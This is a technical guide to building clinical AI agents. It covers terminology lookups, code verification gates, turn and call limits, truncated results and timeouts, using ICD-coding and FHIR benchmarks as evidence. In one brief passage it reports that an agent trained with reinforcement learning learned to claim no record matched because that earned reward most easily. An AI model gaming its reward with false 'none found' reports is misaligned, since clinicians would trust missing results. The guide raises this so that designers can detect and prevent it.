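Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, tested how much reference tools help. Their agents read a hospital discharge summary and assigned ICD-10-CM codes, and the researchers compared these with the codes that professional coders had chosen. They built nine tools:

| Tool | Use |
|---|---|
| `suggest_candidate_codes` | Get suggestions from a trained classifier |
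| `search_alphabetical_index` | Find codes by the name of a condition |
| `search_drug_table` | Find codes for drugs and other substances |
| `search_neoplasm_table` | Find tumor codes by body site |
| `search_external_cause_index` | Find codes for the cause and place of an injury |
| `browse_code_children` | List the narrower codes under a code |
| `verify_code_in_tabular` | Read a code's official entry and coding rules |
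| `lookup_coding_guidelines` | Read the official guidelines |
| `submit_codes` | Submit the final list |

The first tool is optional. Turning it on lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on rare codes but raised GPT-5.2's.

The tools enforce a discovery gate. The harness records every code that a search or browse tool returns, and the verification and submission tools reject any other code, so a model can still write an invented code but cannot submit it.

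The main test used 150 notes, divided into three groups of 50 by how often each note's rarest code appeared in the classifier's training data. Rare codes appeared up to 100 times, uncommon ones 101 to 1,000 times and common ones more than 1,000 times. Another 153 notes involved injuries or external causes, where the rules require several matching codes. A broken wrist, for example, may need codes for the fracture, the fall and the place where it happened.

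Scores combine precision and recall:

```
precision = correct submitted codes / all submitted codes
recall    = correct submitted codes / all codes the coders assigned
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The table compares Claude Opus 4.6 with and without tools. It also includes CodeSeeker, which runs the same model through a fixed series of steps, and PLM-ICD, the trained classifier.

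| Codes | Opus, no tools | Opus with tools | CodeSeeker | PLM-ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, rare | .182 | .354 | .560 | .227 |
| Main test, uncommon | .285 | .425 | .483 | .471 |
| Main test, common | .498 | .577 | .607 | .656 |
| Injury notes, rare | .142 | .276 | .010 | .256 |
| Injury notes, uncommon | .249 | .363 | .027 | .375 |
| Injury notes, common | .050 | .280 | .013 | .435 |

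Tools nearly doubled Opus's score on rare codes in the main test, from .182 to .354. Most of the gain came from precision, which rose from 12.7% to 31.7%, while recall rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. Two other models also roughly doubled their scores on rare codes, but one of them, Qwen 3.5 Plus, did slightly worse on common codes with tools.

The comparison removed all the tools at once, so it doesn't show how much the discovery gate contributed. The agent with tools also wasn't the best system overall. CodeSeeker did much better on rare codes in the main test but almost completely failed on the injury notes.

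### Why verified codes were still wrong

Even with tools, about two-thirds of the rare codes that Opus submitted in the main test did not match the coders' choices. Yock and colleagues found that, across the study, 74% to 95% of false positives were codes the agent had verified before submitting. The verification tool shows that a code exists and which rules apply to it. It doesn't compare the code with the patient's note, so the model still has to decide whether the code fits.

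The high blood pressure code for ex-204, I10, exists and is a correct translation of the SNOMED CT code. But when a patient also has chronic kidney disease, ICD-10-CM generally requires a combined code from the I12 group instead. A validation request for I10 would still return true because the request contains nothing about the patient's kidneys. A clinic can catch this particular mistake with a fixed rule that flags I10 whenever the patient's codes include chronic kidney disease.

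Some of the false positives are debatable. In one case, the agent correctly coded colitis and appendicitis, then added sleep apnea from the patient's medical history. The coders had left it out because nobody treated it during that stay. Yock and colleagues consider the agent's choice defensible.

A discovery gate also can't supply a code that the agent never finds. In the injury notes, 66% to 86% of the missed codes never appeared in any search or browse result, depending on the type. Many were codes for the place of an injury, which the guidelines require even when nothing in the note would lead the agent to look for one.

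Better searches therefore matter as much as the gate. *MTDiag* (2026) reports that exact text searches of a large medical vocabulary missed many terms, while looser searches ranked codes highly because of superficial similarities in wording. In *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool*, Park, Kang and colleagues matched terms from four Korean hospital networks to codes. The correct code was among the top five suggestions for 83% to 99% of terms, but a person still had to choose among them. The researchers also had people expand abbreviations by hand, because an abbreviation such as "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis.

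Another approach, used in *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), is to discard every SNOMED CT code the model proposes and have a program match the diagnosis name to the official list. This prevents invented codes, but a vague or incorrect name will still lead to the wrong code.

### Old codes, other editions and lossy translations

A server's answer is only as current as the release it has loaded. Yock and colleagues used ICD-10-CM files from 2020, which was reasonable for their older hospital notes. In those files, N18.3 is a valid code for stage 3 chronic kidney disease. Since October 2020, US coders have had to use N18.30, N18.31 or N18.32 instead, so a clinic that copied the setup today would submit codes that insurers reject.

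SNOMED CT changes more often. It updates monthly, according to Bernik's *Making AI speak clinical codes*, an article from a terminology vendor. The November 2026 International Edition came out on October 30, according to the US National Library of Medicine (NLM, 2026). In the study by Born and colleagues, about 4% to 5% of the distinct codes that models wrote from memory were real but inactive.

The clinic should fix each server to a named release and store the version with every code the agent writes:

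```json
{
  "system": "[loinc]",
  "version": "2.82",
  "code": "2823-3",
  "display": "Potassium [Moles/volume] in Serum or Plasma"
}
```

Before switching to a new release, staff can load it on a test server and validate every code in the clinic's rules and value sets. They should remove inactive codes from the lists used for new orders and diagnoses but keep them in the lists used for searching, since a chart from 2019 may still contain N18.3.

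SNOMED CT's editions cause a similar problem. It has an international core, to which countries and companies add their own codes. Born and colleagues found that models mixed codes from several editions, including additions by the UK's National Health Service and Kaiser Permanente, a US health care company. A server that holds several editions may accept such a code unless the request names the right edition. IHTSDO warns that its software may need an extra version parameter to specify the edition. The tool should set the edition rather than let the model choose it.

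Translating a code between systems can add or lose meaning. The documentation for *mcp-terminology*, a free connector on PyPI, includes a request to translate the SNOMED CT code 73211009, diabetes of any type, into ICD-10-CM. The usual match is E11.9, type 2 diabetes without complications, because ICD-10-CM's rules treat diabetes of unstated type as type 2. Translating E11.9 back to SNOMED CT would then record a type that no clinician had diagnosed. The harness should keep the original code and add the translated code for billing.

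### How the wrong code hides a potassium result

Suppose that on December 2 an emergency department measured ex-204's potassium with a bedside analyzer. The result was 6.4 mmol/L, and the system stored it under 6298-4, the code for potassium in whole blood. The agent then searches for potassium results using the serum code:

```
GET [base]/Observation?patient=ex-204&code=[loinc]|2823-3&date=ge2026-06-01

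2026-12-01  5.9 mmol/L
```

The request succeeds and the code is valid, but the newer and more dangerous result is missing. The agent may draft a routine repeat test when the patient needs urgent attention. A search with several codes finds both results:

```
GET [base]/Observation?patient=ex-204
    &code=[loinc]|2823-3,[loinc]|6298-4,[loinc]|32713-0&date=ge2026-06-01

2026-12-02  6.4 mmol/L  (whole blood)
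2026-12-01  5.9 mmol/L  (serum or plasma)
```

(The third code is for arterial blood.)

A search that uses a published value set can still miss results. AMA-PCPI's *Potassium*, written for measuring quality of care, contains only 2823-3 and would miss the bedside result. Clinical Architecture's *Potassium, Bld/Ser/Plas* (2023) includes whole blood but not the separate codes for arterial, venous and capillary blood. HL7's list has all of those but lacks 77142-8, a combined code for serum, plasma or blood that Clinical Architecture includes. It also includes the red blood cell code. Red blood cells hold far more potassium than serum, so an agent that treated the two results as equivalent would raise a false alarm.

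The clinic's laboratory staff should therefore write the search list using the codes that appear in the clinic's records, including local codes such as POTAS, because a LOINC search won't find a result that has only a local code. The potassium agent partly avoids this problem because its `recent_lab_results` tool fetches every laboratory result since June, regardless of code. But that works only if the bedside analyzer's results carry the laboratory category.

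### When an empty result proves nothing

An agent that searches with the wrong code may find no matching record and report that none exists. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this error by asking GPT-5.6 Luna questions about synthetic charts, such as whether a patient received a vaccine during the most recent completed visit. In FHIR, a completed visit has the status `finished`, and `completed` isn't a valid visit status. Half the runs included a note explaining this.

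With the note, the share of fully correct runs rose from 40.7% to 51.3%, but accuracy fell on the 900 questions in each condition where the chart held too little evidence for an answer. Without the note, the agent found the right visit in 661 of these cases and correctly reported insufficient evidence in 49.2% of all 900. With the note, it found the visit every time but correctly reported insufficient evidence in only 29.3%. Some of the correct answers without the note had apparently come from failed searches. Once the agent found the visit, it often misread the records.

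Training can encourage the same habit. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) describes an agent that initially learned to report that no record matched because that was the easiest way to earn a reward.

A search tool should return a separate status for each outcome, for example "search complete, no results", "search incomplete" and "invalid code". The agent may report that no result exists only if the search was complete, and it should name the codes and dates searched. Tests should check how the agent reached a "none found" answer, since the answer may be right by accident.

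### What code searches reveal

A terminology search for "Alex Example kidney transplant rejection" sends a patient's name and diagnosis to whoever runs the server, while a search for "potassium" reveals almost nothing. Even without a name, a series of searches for rare conditions from a small clinic could identify a patient, particularly if the operator can match the search times to appointments. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the operator can still read the searches.

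The operator may also pass searches on to other services. A page on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, describes a community connector that forwards every search to services run by the World Health Organization and NLM. The page tells users to remove patient names, free-text notes and record identifiers before searching. The connector described on PyPI can send the input and output of every call to a separate monitoring service if the operator turns this on. IHTSDO says its software discards search content after replying, although the hosting company may keep ordinary access logs.

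To limit what leaves the clinic, the search tool should accept only a short test or condition name, and the harness should block any search that contains the current patient's name, record number or date of birth. These checks won't catch every identifying detail in free text. For the potassium agent, the clinic can allow only searches that match a list of laboratory test names.

### Public, contracted and self-hosted servers

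| | Public server | Contracted or national server | Self-hosted server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The operator can see searches, often without a contract | The operator can see searches, under agreed terms | Searches stay within the clinic's systems |
| Licensing | May permit browsing but not clinical use | Terms should cover codes in patient records | The clinic obtains its own licenses |
| Reliability | May limit calls or close without notice | The contract can promise availability and set release dates | The clinic handles outages and loads new releases |

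Licensing matters most for SNOMED CT. According to IHTSDO's summary of the terms, people without a full license may explore SNOMED CT through the connector but may not copy its codes into a record system. NLM says full use is free in the United States and other member territories, but the clinic still has to accept the license.

Public servers can also be slow or disappear. By default, IHTSDO's software allows a total of ten calls a minute for everyone using the same server process. At two terminology calls per patient, a nightly review of 30 patients would take around six minutes even if nobody else used the server. The community connector on Glama dropped SNOMED CT, partly because its developer could no longer find a public server.

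National servers may have separate access rules for people and software. NHS Scotland's *Terminology Server* lets anyone with a Google or GitHub account browse, but a clinic that wants to connect an application has to contact the team that runs it.

A public server is suitable for testing tools with synthetic patients. For live use, most small clinics are better off with a contracted server, because keeping a self-hosted one up to date takes regular work. A hospital with its own terminology staff has good reason to run the server itself.

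### Terminology settings for the potassium review

| Setting | Choice for the potassium agent |
|---|---|
| Server | Contracted or self-hosted, with LOINC and the US edition of SNOMED CT |
| Access | Read-only, with no record server token |
| Search text | Names from a list of laboratory tests |
| Version | LOINC 2.82, changed only after staff test a new release |
| New orders | Only 2823-3 |
| Reading results | All laboratory results since June, then a staff-approved list of potassium codes |
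| No results | Report "none found" only after a complete search |
| Server unavailable | Do not draft the order, and state this in the summary |

The drafting tool applies the discovery gate and then two further checks:

```python
def draft_lab_order(loinc_code, reason):
    if loinc_code not in run.codes_found:
        return "Rejected: find this code with a search first."
    if not terminology.is_active(loinc_code, version="2.82"):
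        return "Rejected: this code is not active."
    if loinc_code not in clinic.permitted_tests:
        return "Rejected: the clinic does not allow this test."
    return save_draft(loinc_code, reason)
```

The harness has to keep the list of codes found during the run and pass it to this check, because a server using the current version of MCP can't rely on state from earlier calls. The harness must build the list from the terminology server's replies, not from the model's output.

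Because the agent may order only one test, the clinic could write 2823-3 directly into the drafting tool and skip both terminology calls. If the clinic later lets the agent order from a larger catalog, the search and the gate become necessary. The approval screen would then have to name the specimen, so that Dr. Lee can notice a request for potassium in red blood cells. That request would pass the first two checks, and it would pass the third if the catalog included the test.

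## Setting limits on turns, tool calls and returned data

An agent can obey every rule on access, approval and codes and still do far too much, for example by running the same search hundreds of times or reading a whole chart to answer a question about one result. A clinic can cap five quantities in each run:

| Limit | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Model responses | How many calls each response makes |
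| Tool calls | Requests to all tools or to one named tool | How much data each call returns |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Which patients the text describes |
| Cost | Money spent on the run | Harm from a cheap call |
| Returned data | Records, characters or patients | Calls that return nothing |

(A token here is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and is unrelated to the access tokens described earlier.)

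### How the limits multiply

A turn limit on its own permits a great deal of reading, because each turn can hold several calls and each call can return many records:

```
maximum calls     = turns × calls per turn
                  = 100 × 5 = 500

maximum resources = turns × calls per turn × resources per call
                  = 100 × 5 × 50 = 25,000
```

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on hospital records that averaged about 9,000 FHIR resources per patient. An agent with these limits could therefore copy nearly three complete records. If its access token covered the whole practice, it could instead open a different patient's chart with each call and read from 500 charts.

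Paging can also multiply the amount of data a call returns. In the adrenal insufficiency case described earlier, the agent asked for 50 conditions per page and up to five pages, so a single call could have returned 250 conditions.

Token use grows faster than the number of turns, because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model on every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 10) = 110,000 tokens over ten turns, not counting the original prompt. Over 100 turns it reads 10.1 million, about 92 times as many. The bill rises less steeply, because Anthropic and other providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and harnesses summarize long conversations. But a run that loops for 100 turns can still cost far more than ten runs of ten turns.

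### Defaults in current toolkits

OpenAI's toolkit caps turns by default, but many other limits stay off until a developer sets them. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists no default limit on turns or cost. LangChain can limit calls to all tools or to one named tool, and its *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* describes a separate limit on model calls. Docker's *Budget* covers limits on spending, tokens and working time.

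| Toolkit and limit | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, turns | None | The run ends with an error and no final answer |
| Anthropic, cost | None | The same, after the current response finishes |
| OpenAI (JavaScript), turns | 10 | The harness raises an error |
| LangChain, model calls | None | The run ends, or raises an error if the developer prefers |
| LangChain, tool calls | None | The harness blocks further calls, and the run continues |
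| Docker, cost, tokens or time | None | The run stops and a message names the limit it reached |

The same turn limit can mean different things in different toolkits. OpenAI's *Runner* counts each model call, with any tool calls it triggers, as one turn, although OpenAI's guide also uses "turn" for a whole run. LangChain's LangGraph limits steps in a graph, and one turn can use several steps. Anthropic's documentation used to describe a count of only turns with tool calls, but Anthropic now tells developers to add one for the final text reply. A clinic should test the limit after each upgrade by setting it very low and checking where the agent stops.

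Developers also need to know when a count resets. In Anthropic's toolkit, a user message that is still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit resets the turn count, while the cost total carries over until someone clears the conversation. LangChain lets developers set separate limits for a single run and for the whole conversation. None of these limits prevents a faulty scheduling program from starting 3,000 runs in a night, so the clinic should also cap the number of runs.

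Spending can exceed the cost limit in Anthropic's harness because the cost of a response is known only after it arrives. The excess can be as much as the price of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

### What a turn limit can and cannot stop

A turn limit reliably ends a loop, which also caps the cost. It protects less well against bulk reading, as the multiplication above shows, and does not protect against an early mistake.

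Suppose an agent that can place active orders reads the potassium result in its first turn and orders ten times the correct dose of a potassium-lowering drug in its second. A turn limit low enough to block that order would also block the normal potassium review, which takes five turns. A limit that is tighter but still allows the order could increase the harm by ending the run before the agent reads a result that would have exposed the mistake. The permissions and approvals described earlier have to prevent the order.

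### Loop detection in PhysicianBench

A harness can end a stuck run long before it reaches the turn limit. For PhysicianBench, Liu and colleagues wrote a harness of about 300 lines that allows 100 steps and also stops an agent under any of four conditions:

| Condition | Threshold | How it might arise in the potassium review |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns the same error | Five consecutive calls | The record server rejects an expired access token |
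| A call repeats with the same arguments and result | Five times in a row | The agent keeps searching for results since June |
| A group of calls repeats, in any order | Five times within ten steps | The agent keeps fetching results, medicines and diagnoses together |
| The agent makes no call with a new combination of tool and arguments | 15 consecutive steps | The agent alternates between two old searches |

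The harness passes each error back to the model, so the agent gets several chances to correct a badly formed request before the first rule applies.

These rules detect repetition, but an unproductive agent doesn't always repeat itself. If it searches for potassium results on June 1, then June 2, then June 3, every call has new arguments, so none of the four rules applies and the agent can continue to step 100. A clinic can catch some of these cases by also counting consecutive calls that return no new records.

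The rules are less suitable for writes. PhysicianBench's tools return the new record after each write. If every new record has its own identifier, five identical orders produce five different results, so they don't count as repeats under the second rule. An agent that made one call per step could create about 15 duplicate orders before the fourth rule stopped it. A limit on each write tool is much safer. The potassium agent needs to draft one order and one message, so the harness can refuse a second call to either tool.

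Loop detection can also stop an agent that is working correctly. If an agent checks every few minutes whether a repeat test has come back, it makes the same call and gets the same empty result each time. The clinic should give this checking to a conventional program, which can start a new agent run when the result arrives.

### Do more calls mean better work?

Average calls per task in PhysicianBench ranged from 16.2 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 42.4 for Kimi-K2.6. More calls didn't reliably produce better results. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.9 calls, almost the same as Kimi-K2.6, but completed more than two and a half times as many tasks. Grok-4.20 made about as many calls as Claude Opus 4.7, averaging 16.7, but did far worse.

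Extra calls may help when they find something useful. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 and found that GPT-5.5 made many more calls on the tasks where it did better. They suggest that GPT-5.5 explored more of the chart and so based its conclusions more firmly on it. This is plausible, but they did not test it by giving one model different call limits.

The adrenal insufficiency case shows how calls can add up without helping. After retrieving the patient's list of conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 searched for four diagnosis codes, E24, D35, E23 and E03, and each search returned nothing. The empty result for E03 was also misleading, because the list already contained E03.9, a more specific code for an underactive thyroid.

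A change in an agent's call count is therefore a more useful warning than the count itself, which doesn't show whether the agent is careless or thorough. If the potassium agent normally makes seven calls and suddenly averages 20, staff should look for a broken search or a changed tool.

### Why returned data needs its own limit

Lee, Bach and colleagues first tried giving models the entire patient record, which consistently failed because a record averaged about 3 million tokens, more than even large models could accept at once. With around 9,000 resources per record, each resource averages roughly 330 tokens, so a call that returns 50 resources adds about 17,000 tokens to the conversation.

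FHIR-AgentBench tested agents that had to search for the data they needed. Its 2,931 questions are about real, de-identified hospital patients and are based on questions collected from clinicians. The main search tool fetched every resource of one type for one patient, such as all observations. Some agents had a single retrieval step before answering, while others could search, read the results and search again. Some could also write short programs to filter and count the results. All the models had a limit of 32,000 tokens, which two calls returning 50 resources each would exceed.

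The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Model | Single turn | Multiple turns | Single turn, with code | Multiple turns, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 22% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | 20% | 39% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 20% | 33% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 16% | 36% | 46% |

Without code, extra turns slightly lowered accuracy for all four models. With o4-mini, extra turns let the agent find 71% of the relevant resources, up from 58%, but only 33% of the resources it retrieved were relevant, down from 41%. With code, extra turns helped every model, probably because a program can pick out the relevant entries without the model reading them all.

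In another test, single-turn agents wrote their own filtered FHIR requests instead of fetching all resources of one type, and answered 25% to 32% of questions correctly. Every model did better this way than in the single-turn setup without code, even though the filtered requests missed more of the relevant data.

All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher, but the case for filtering is likely to hold after these scores are out of date. A clinic can filter most simply by putting the filter inside the tool, as `recent_lab_results` does with its date range, so that the model never receives most of the irrelevant records.

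Limits can also be too tight. One FHIR-AgentBench question asked whether a patient had received a particular ultrasound-guided treatment during the first hospital visit. The agent found the visit but had used its only retrieval call, so it could not look up the procedures. It replied that it could not find the procedure, although the patient had received it. A clinician could easily take that reply to mean that the treatment never happened.

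### A shortened result must say that it is incomplete

No single record limit suits every question. About 80% of FHIR-AgentBench questions needed two resources or fewer, but one needed 2,257. The correct answer to another question was 68, the number of times staff had recorded a patient's ostomy output. If a tool returned only the first 50 entries without indicating that there were more, an agent would answer 50 even if it counted correctly.

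In the adrenal insufficiency case, the agent's first search for conditions had a limit of 20 and returned exactly 20. A wider search later found 47. The searches for laboratory results and vital signs each had a limit of 50 and returned 50, so those lists may have been incomplete too. An agent should treat a result that exactly fills its limit as incomplete until it has checked for more records.

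PhysicianBench handles long text better. Its harness cuts any tool result at 10,000 characters and adds a notice beginning "output truncated, showing first N of M characters". The notice also suggests narrowing the search, for example by code or date.

Cutting by characters has a drawback, because the cut can fall in the middle of a record. A potassium of 5.9 could become a potassium of 5. It is better to cut between complete records, put the newest first and state what the result covers:

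```json
{
  "status": "search incomplete",
  "returned": 50,
  "total_matches": 312,
  "order": "newest first",
  "dates_covered": "2026-10-03 to 2026-12-01",
  "to_see_more": "Search for one test or a shorter date range"
}
```

Returning the newest results first matters as much as including the notice. If the server returned the oldest first, the agent would receive fifty results from June and miss December's potassium of 5.9. The harness should also copy the notice into the "not seen" list on the approval screen, in case the model leaves it out of its summary.

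### Choosing a turn limit from trial runs

Published limits vary too much to copy. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black et al., 2025) allowed eight rounds because its tasks needed only a few steps, and counted a run that exceeded the limit as a failure. Each round held one request or the final answer, so the potassium review's seven calls and final answer would have used all eight. PhysicianBench has longer tasks and allows more than twelve times as many steps.

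A clinic can instead measure its own agent:

1. Run the agent on synthetic patients, including some with long and complicated charts, with a ceiling far above the expected number of turns.
2. Check the drafts and the summary from each run, and mark the run as successful or failed.
3. Plot the number of turns for the successful runs only.
4. Choose a high percentile and add a margin.
5. Count how many successful runs the limit would have cut off, and look at which patients they involved.

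Here is an invented example. The clinic makes 100 trial runs of the potassium review with a ceiling of 30 turns, and 90 succeed:

```
Turns   Successful runs (one # per run)
  5     #########################################  41
  6     ########################                   24
  7     ############                               12
  8     ######                                      6
  9     ###                                         3
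 10     ##                                          2
 12     #                                           1
 17     #                                           1
```

Of the ten failed runs, five finished with a wrong draft or summary, four of them in five to seven turns and one after 11. The other five looped until they reached the limit.

For the 95th percentile, the clinic takes 95% of 90, which is 85.5, and looks at the 86th run in order. That run took nine turns. A margin of 25% gives 11.25, which rounds up to 12. The clinic then compares this limit with some alternatives:

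| Turn limit | Successful runs cut off | Looping runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49 of 90 (54%) | 5 of 5 |
| 7 | 13 of 90 (14%) | 5 of 5 |
| 9 | 4 of 90 (4%) | 5 of 5 |
| 12 | 1 of 90 (1%) | 5 of 5 |
| 20 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 5 |

Every limit in the table stops all five loops, so a very low limit has little extra benefit and cuts off good work. If a clinician has to redo a cut-off review by hand, a limit of 20 may be worth the eight extra turns in a few looping runs, because it saves one more good run in 90 than a limit of 12. If the agent is expensive and handing over is easy, 12 is better. A turn limit cannot separate the four bad runs that finished in five to seven turns from the good ones, because most good runs took just as long.

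The clinic should leave failed runs out of the percentile. Including all 100 runs would raise the 95th percentile from nine turns to 17, so the limit would be based partly on the loops it is meant to stop.

Small trials don't reliably show how many turns the longest runs need. A limit of 20 cut off none of the 90 successful runs, but by a common statistical rule of thumb, the true share of such runs it would cut off could still be as high as about 3 in 90, or 3%. The clinic should also examine the run that took 17 turns. If it involved a patient with kidney failure and hundreds of results, a limit of 12 would tend to fail the patients who most need a careful review. A separate, higher limit for long charts might be fairer than a single limit.

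Call limits need a new trial when the model changes, because models can differ in how many calls they make for the same work. In PhysicianBench, average calls per task fell from 25.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 16.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 on the same tasks and harness. Such averages can't replace a trial, because they don't show how many good runs needed far more calls than usual.

### Handing over unfinished work

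When an agent reaches a limit, the clinician needs to know what it did and what it left undone. Some toolkits make this hard to find out. LangGraph raises an error when a run uses up its steps, as LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* explains. A forum user, nirgi, reports in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* that this error leaves the caller without the agent's partial work. Another developer describes the same problem with OpenAI's toolkit in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*. These are individual reports, but a clinic can easily check for the problem by forcing a run to hit its limit.

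According to OpenAI, developers using its Python toolkit can add a handler that returns a message of their choice instead of an error when the agent runs out of turns. Anthropic's toolkit returns the error with a session identifier, which the harness can use to resume the session with its earlier context. But resuming a run that was looping may only continue the loop, so a person should look at the log first.

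The harness should write the handover notice from its own log. A model that has run out of turns cannot write one, and its account might include work it never finished. For a run that stopped after drafting the order, the notice might look like this:

```
Status       Stopped at the limit of 12 turns
Patient      Alex Example, record ex-204
Result       Potassium 5.9 mmol/L on 2026-12-01
Read         Laboratory results since June, medicines, diagnoses
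Saved        Draft order for a repeat potassium test, unsigned
Not done     Message to the patient, summary
Last calls   Search for serum potassium tests, repeated three times
Next step    Dr. Lee reviews the result and the draft
```

With Anthropic's toolkit, the harness has to handle the limit in two places, because a single-shot run first returns an error result and then raises an exception:

```python
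options = ClaudeAgentOptions(max_turns=12, max_budget_usd=cost_limit)
finished = False

try:
    async for message in query(prompt=task, options=options):
        if isinstance(message, ResultMessage):
            finished = (message.subtype == "success")
except Exception as error:
    run_log.add(error)

if not finished:
    send_handover(run_log, to="clinician on duty")
```

(The code leaves out the permission settings shown earlier.) The same notice goes out if the session crashes or runs out of money.

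A softer limit lets the agent write its own summary before the run ends. When LangChain's tool-call limit takes effect, the harness blocks the tool but lets the run continue, so the model can still summarize the information it has. A clinic can do something similar by removing all the tools one turn before the limit and asking for a summary. The harness's notice should still accompany the summary.

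It is less clear whether an agent works better if the harness tells it how many turns remain. The count could help the agent read the most important data first and leave time for a summary, but it could also lead the agent to skip a check or guess a code when few turns remain. The clinic can test this by adding a message such as "4 turns left" to half of its trial runs and comparing the number of successful runs, missed checks and unfinished summaries in each half.

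### Limits for the potassium review

| Limit | Setting | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per run | 12 | Stop and hand over |
| Tool calls per run | 20 | Block further calls and ask for a summary |
| Draft orders and draft messages | One of each | Refuse the call and continue |
| Laboratory results per call | 50, newest first | Mark the result as incomplete |
| Records per run | 300 | Refuse further reads and ask for a summary |
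| Patients per run | One | The access token permits no others |
| Cost per run | Twice the most expensive successful trial run | Stop and hand over |
| Repeated errors or identical calls | Five | Stop and hand over |

The limit on records directly restricts how much data the agent receives, which the turn and call limits cannot do. Twelve turns with five calls each would allow 60 calls. The call limit reduces that to 20, but 20 calls of 50 records could still return 1,000 records. If patient ex-204 has 600 laboratory results since June, the agent receives the newest 50 and a notice that more exist. It can then use the laboratory staff's list of codes to search for earlier potassium values without reading the other results.

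## Setting timeouts and handling calls that do not finish

A turn limit does not stop an agent that is waiting for a reply. If the record server accepts a request and never replies, the potassium agent can stay in its first turn all night without reaching any limit on turns, calls, records or cost. Only a timeout ends the wait, and it shows only that no reply came in time. The harness can safely repeat a read after a timeout, but a write may already have changed the patient's record.

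### Five clocks that have to fit together

| Clock | What it limits | What happens if it is too short |
|---|---|---|
| Call | One attempt at one request | The harness abandons requests that would have succeeded |
| Retries | All attempts at a request, with the waits between them | The last attempt gets too little time |
| Session | The whole run | The agent leaves drafts without a summary |
| Access token | How long the record server accepts the agent's credentials | Calls late in the run fail |
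| Approval | How long a proposed call waits for a person | The harness refuses calls before anyone sees them |

Suppose the harness allows three attempts of 20 seconds each, with waits of 2 and 4 seconds between them:

```
 0–20 s   first attempt
20–22 s   wait
22–42 s   second attempt
42–46 s   wait
46–66 s   third attempt
```

The full sequence, with three attempts of up to 20 seconds each, can take 66 seconds. An outer limit of 60 seconds leaves only 14 seconds for the third attempt if the first two time out, so that attempt fails if the server needs 15 seconds to reply. The outer limit should be longer than the full sequence can take.

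Retries also multiply when more than one program makes them. If the harness calls a tool three times and the MCP server makes three attempts for each call, the record server can receive nine requests over more than three minutes. Only one program should retry, preferably the one that talks to the record server, because it can distinguish a timeout from a rejected request that will never succeed.

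The access token has to outlast the run. If the token has 40 seconds left when the sequence above begins, it expires before the third attempt starts. The harness should check the token's remaining time before the first turn. Approvals are harder to fit within a token's lifetime, because a clinician may not answer until after an hour-long token has expired. For long waits, the harness should save the proposed call, pause the session clock and obtain a new token before it continues.

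### Time limits in the ICD coding study

Yock and colleagues gave each session of their ICD coding agent up to 200 turns, 200 tool calls and 600 seconds. No session reached the turn or call limit, yet between 0% and 18% of sessions failed, depending on the model. These are the results without the optional classifier tool. The last column is calculated from the averages:

| Model | Average time | Average calls | Failed sessions | Time for 200 calls at that pace |
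|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91 s | 59 | 0% | about 310 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 s | 64 | 0% | about 640 s |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 224 s | 78 | 12% | about 570 s |
| Mistral Large 3 | 265 s | 73 | 6% | about 730 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 358 s | 87 | 18% | about 820 s |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 363 s | 71 | 8% | about 1,020 s |

At their average pace, four of the six models would run out of time before making 200 calls, so the call limit had little effect on them. The failure rate combines timeouts, API errors and sessions that the harness flagged as stuck, so it doesn't show how many sessions needed more time. A clinic should log these causes separately, because a longer time limit helps only with timeouts.

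When a session failed, the harness automatically submitted the codes the agent had collected so far. That suits a benchmark, since every note needs a score and a partial list should get partial credit. The submitted codes may have been fairly accurate, because the agents tended to find correct codes earlier than incorrect ones.

In a live record, a partial list of diagnosis codes is dangerous because it looks like a complete one. Suppose an agent finds that patient ex-204 has high blood pressure and collects the code I10, then times out before it reaches the kidney disease. If the harness submitted the list automatically, it would record a code that is wrong for this patient and omit a diagnosis that affects which drugs are safe. The harness should instead save the list as a draft marked incomplete and pass it to a person.

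### A timed-out read means "unknown"

Suppose another of the clinic's agents checks for allergies before it drafts a prescription for penicillin, and the search times out. The agent must report that the patient's allergies are unknown. If it reports "no allergies", the patient could receive a drug that causes a severe reaction.

FHIR keeps these cases apart. HL7 requires a server to return an error status when it cannot carry out a search, and a successful search with no matches returns an empty bundle. The distinction usually disappears in the tool's own code, when a developer catches the error and returns an empty list so that the program doesn't crash. The separate search statuses described earlier prevent this, provided that one of them covers a failed search:

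| What happened | Tool returns | What the agent may report |
|---|---|---|
| Search succeeded with matches | `complete`, with the entries | The recorded allergies |
| Search succeeded without matches | `complete`, with no entries | "No allergies recorded" |
| Some pages arrived, then a timeout | `incomplete`, with the entries | The allergies found, and that there may be more |
| Every attempt failed | `unknown` | "Could not check allergies" |

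Even "no allergies recorded" is weaker than "no known allergies", which a clinician enters after asking the patient.

Clinical scores can hide missing data in the same way. One prompt that Du and colleagues used for PhysAssistBench tells the model to count missing parts of a score as zero and to say so in the answer. A common stroke-risk score gives two points for a previous stroke, so a timed-out search of the patient's history could make the risk look much lower than it is. An agent should leave the score unfinished if a part is missing because a call failed.

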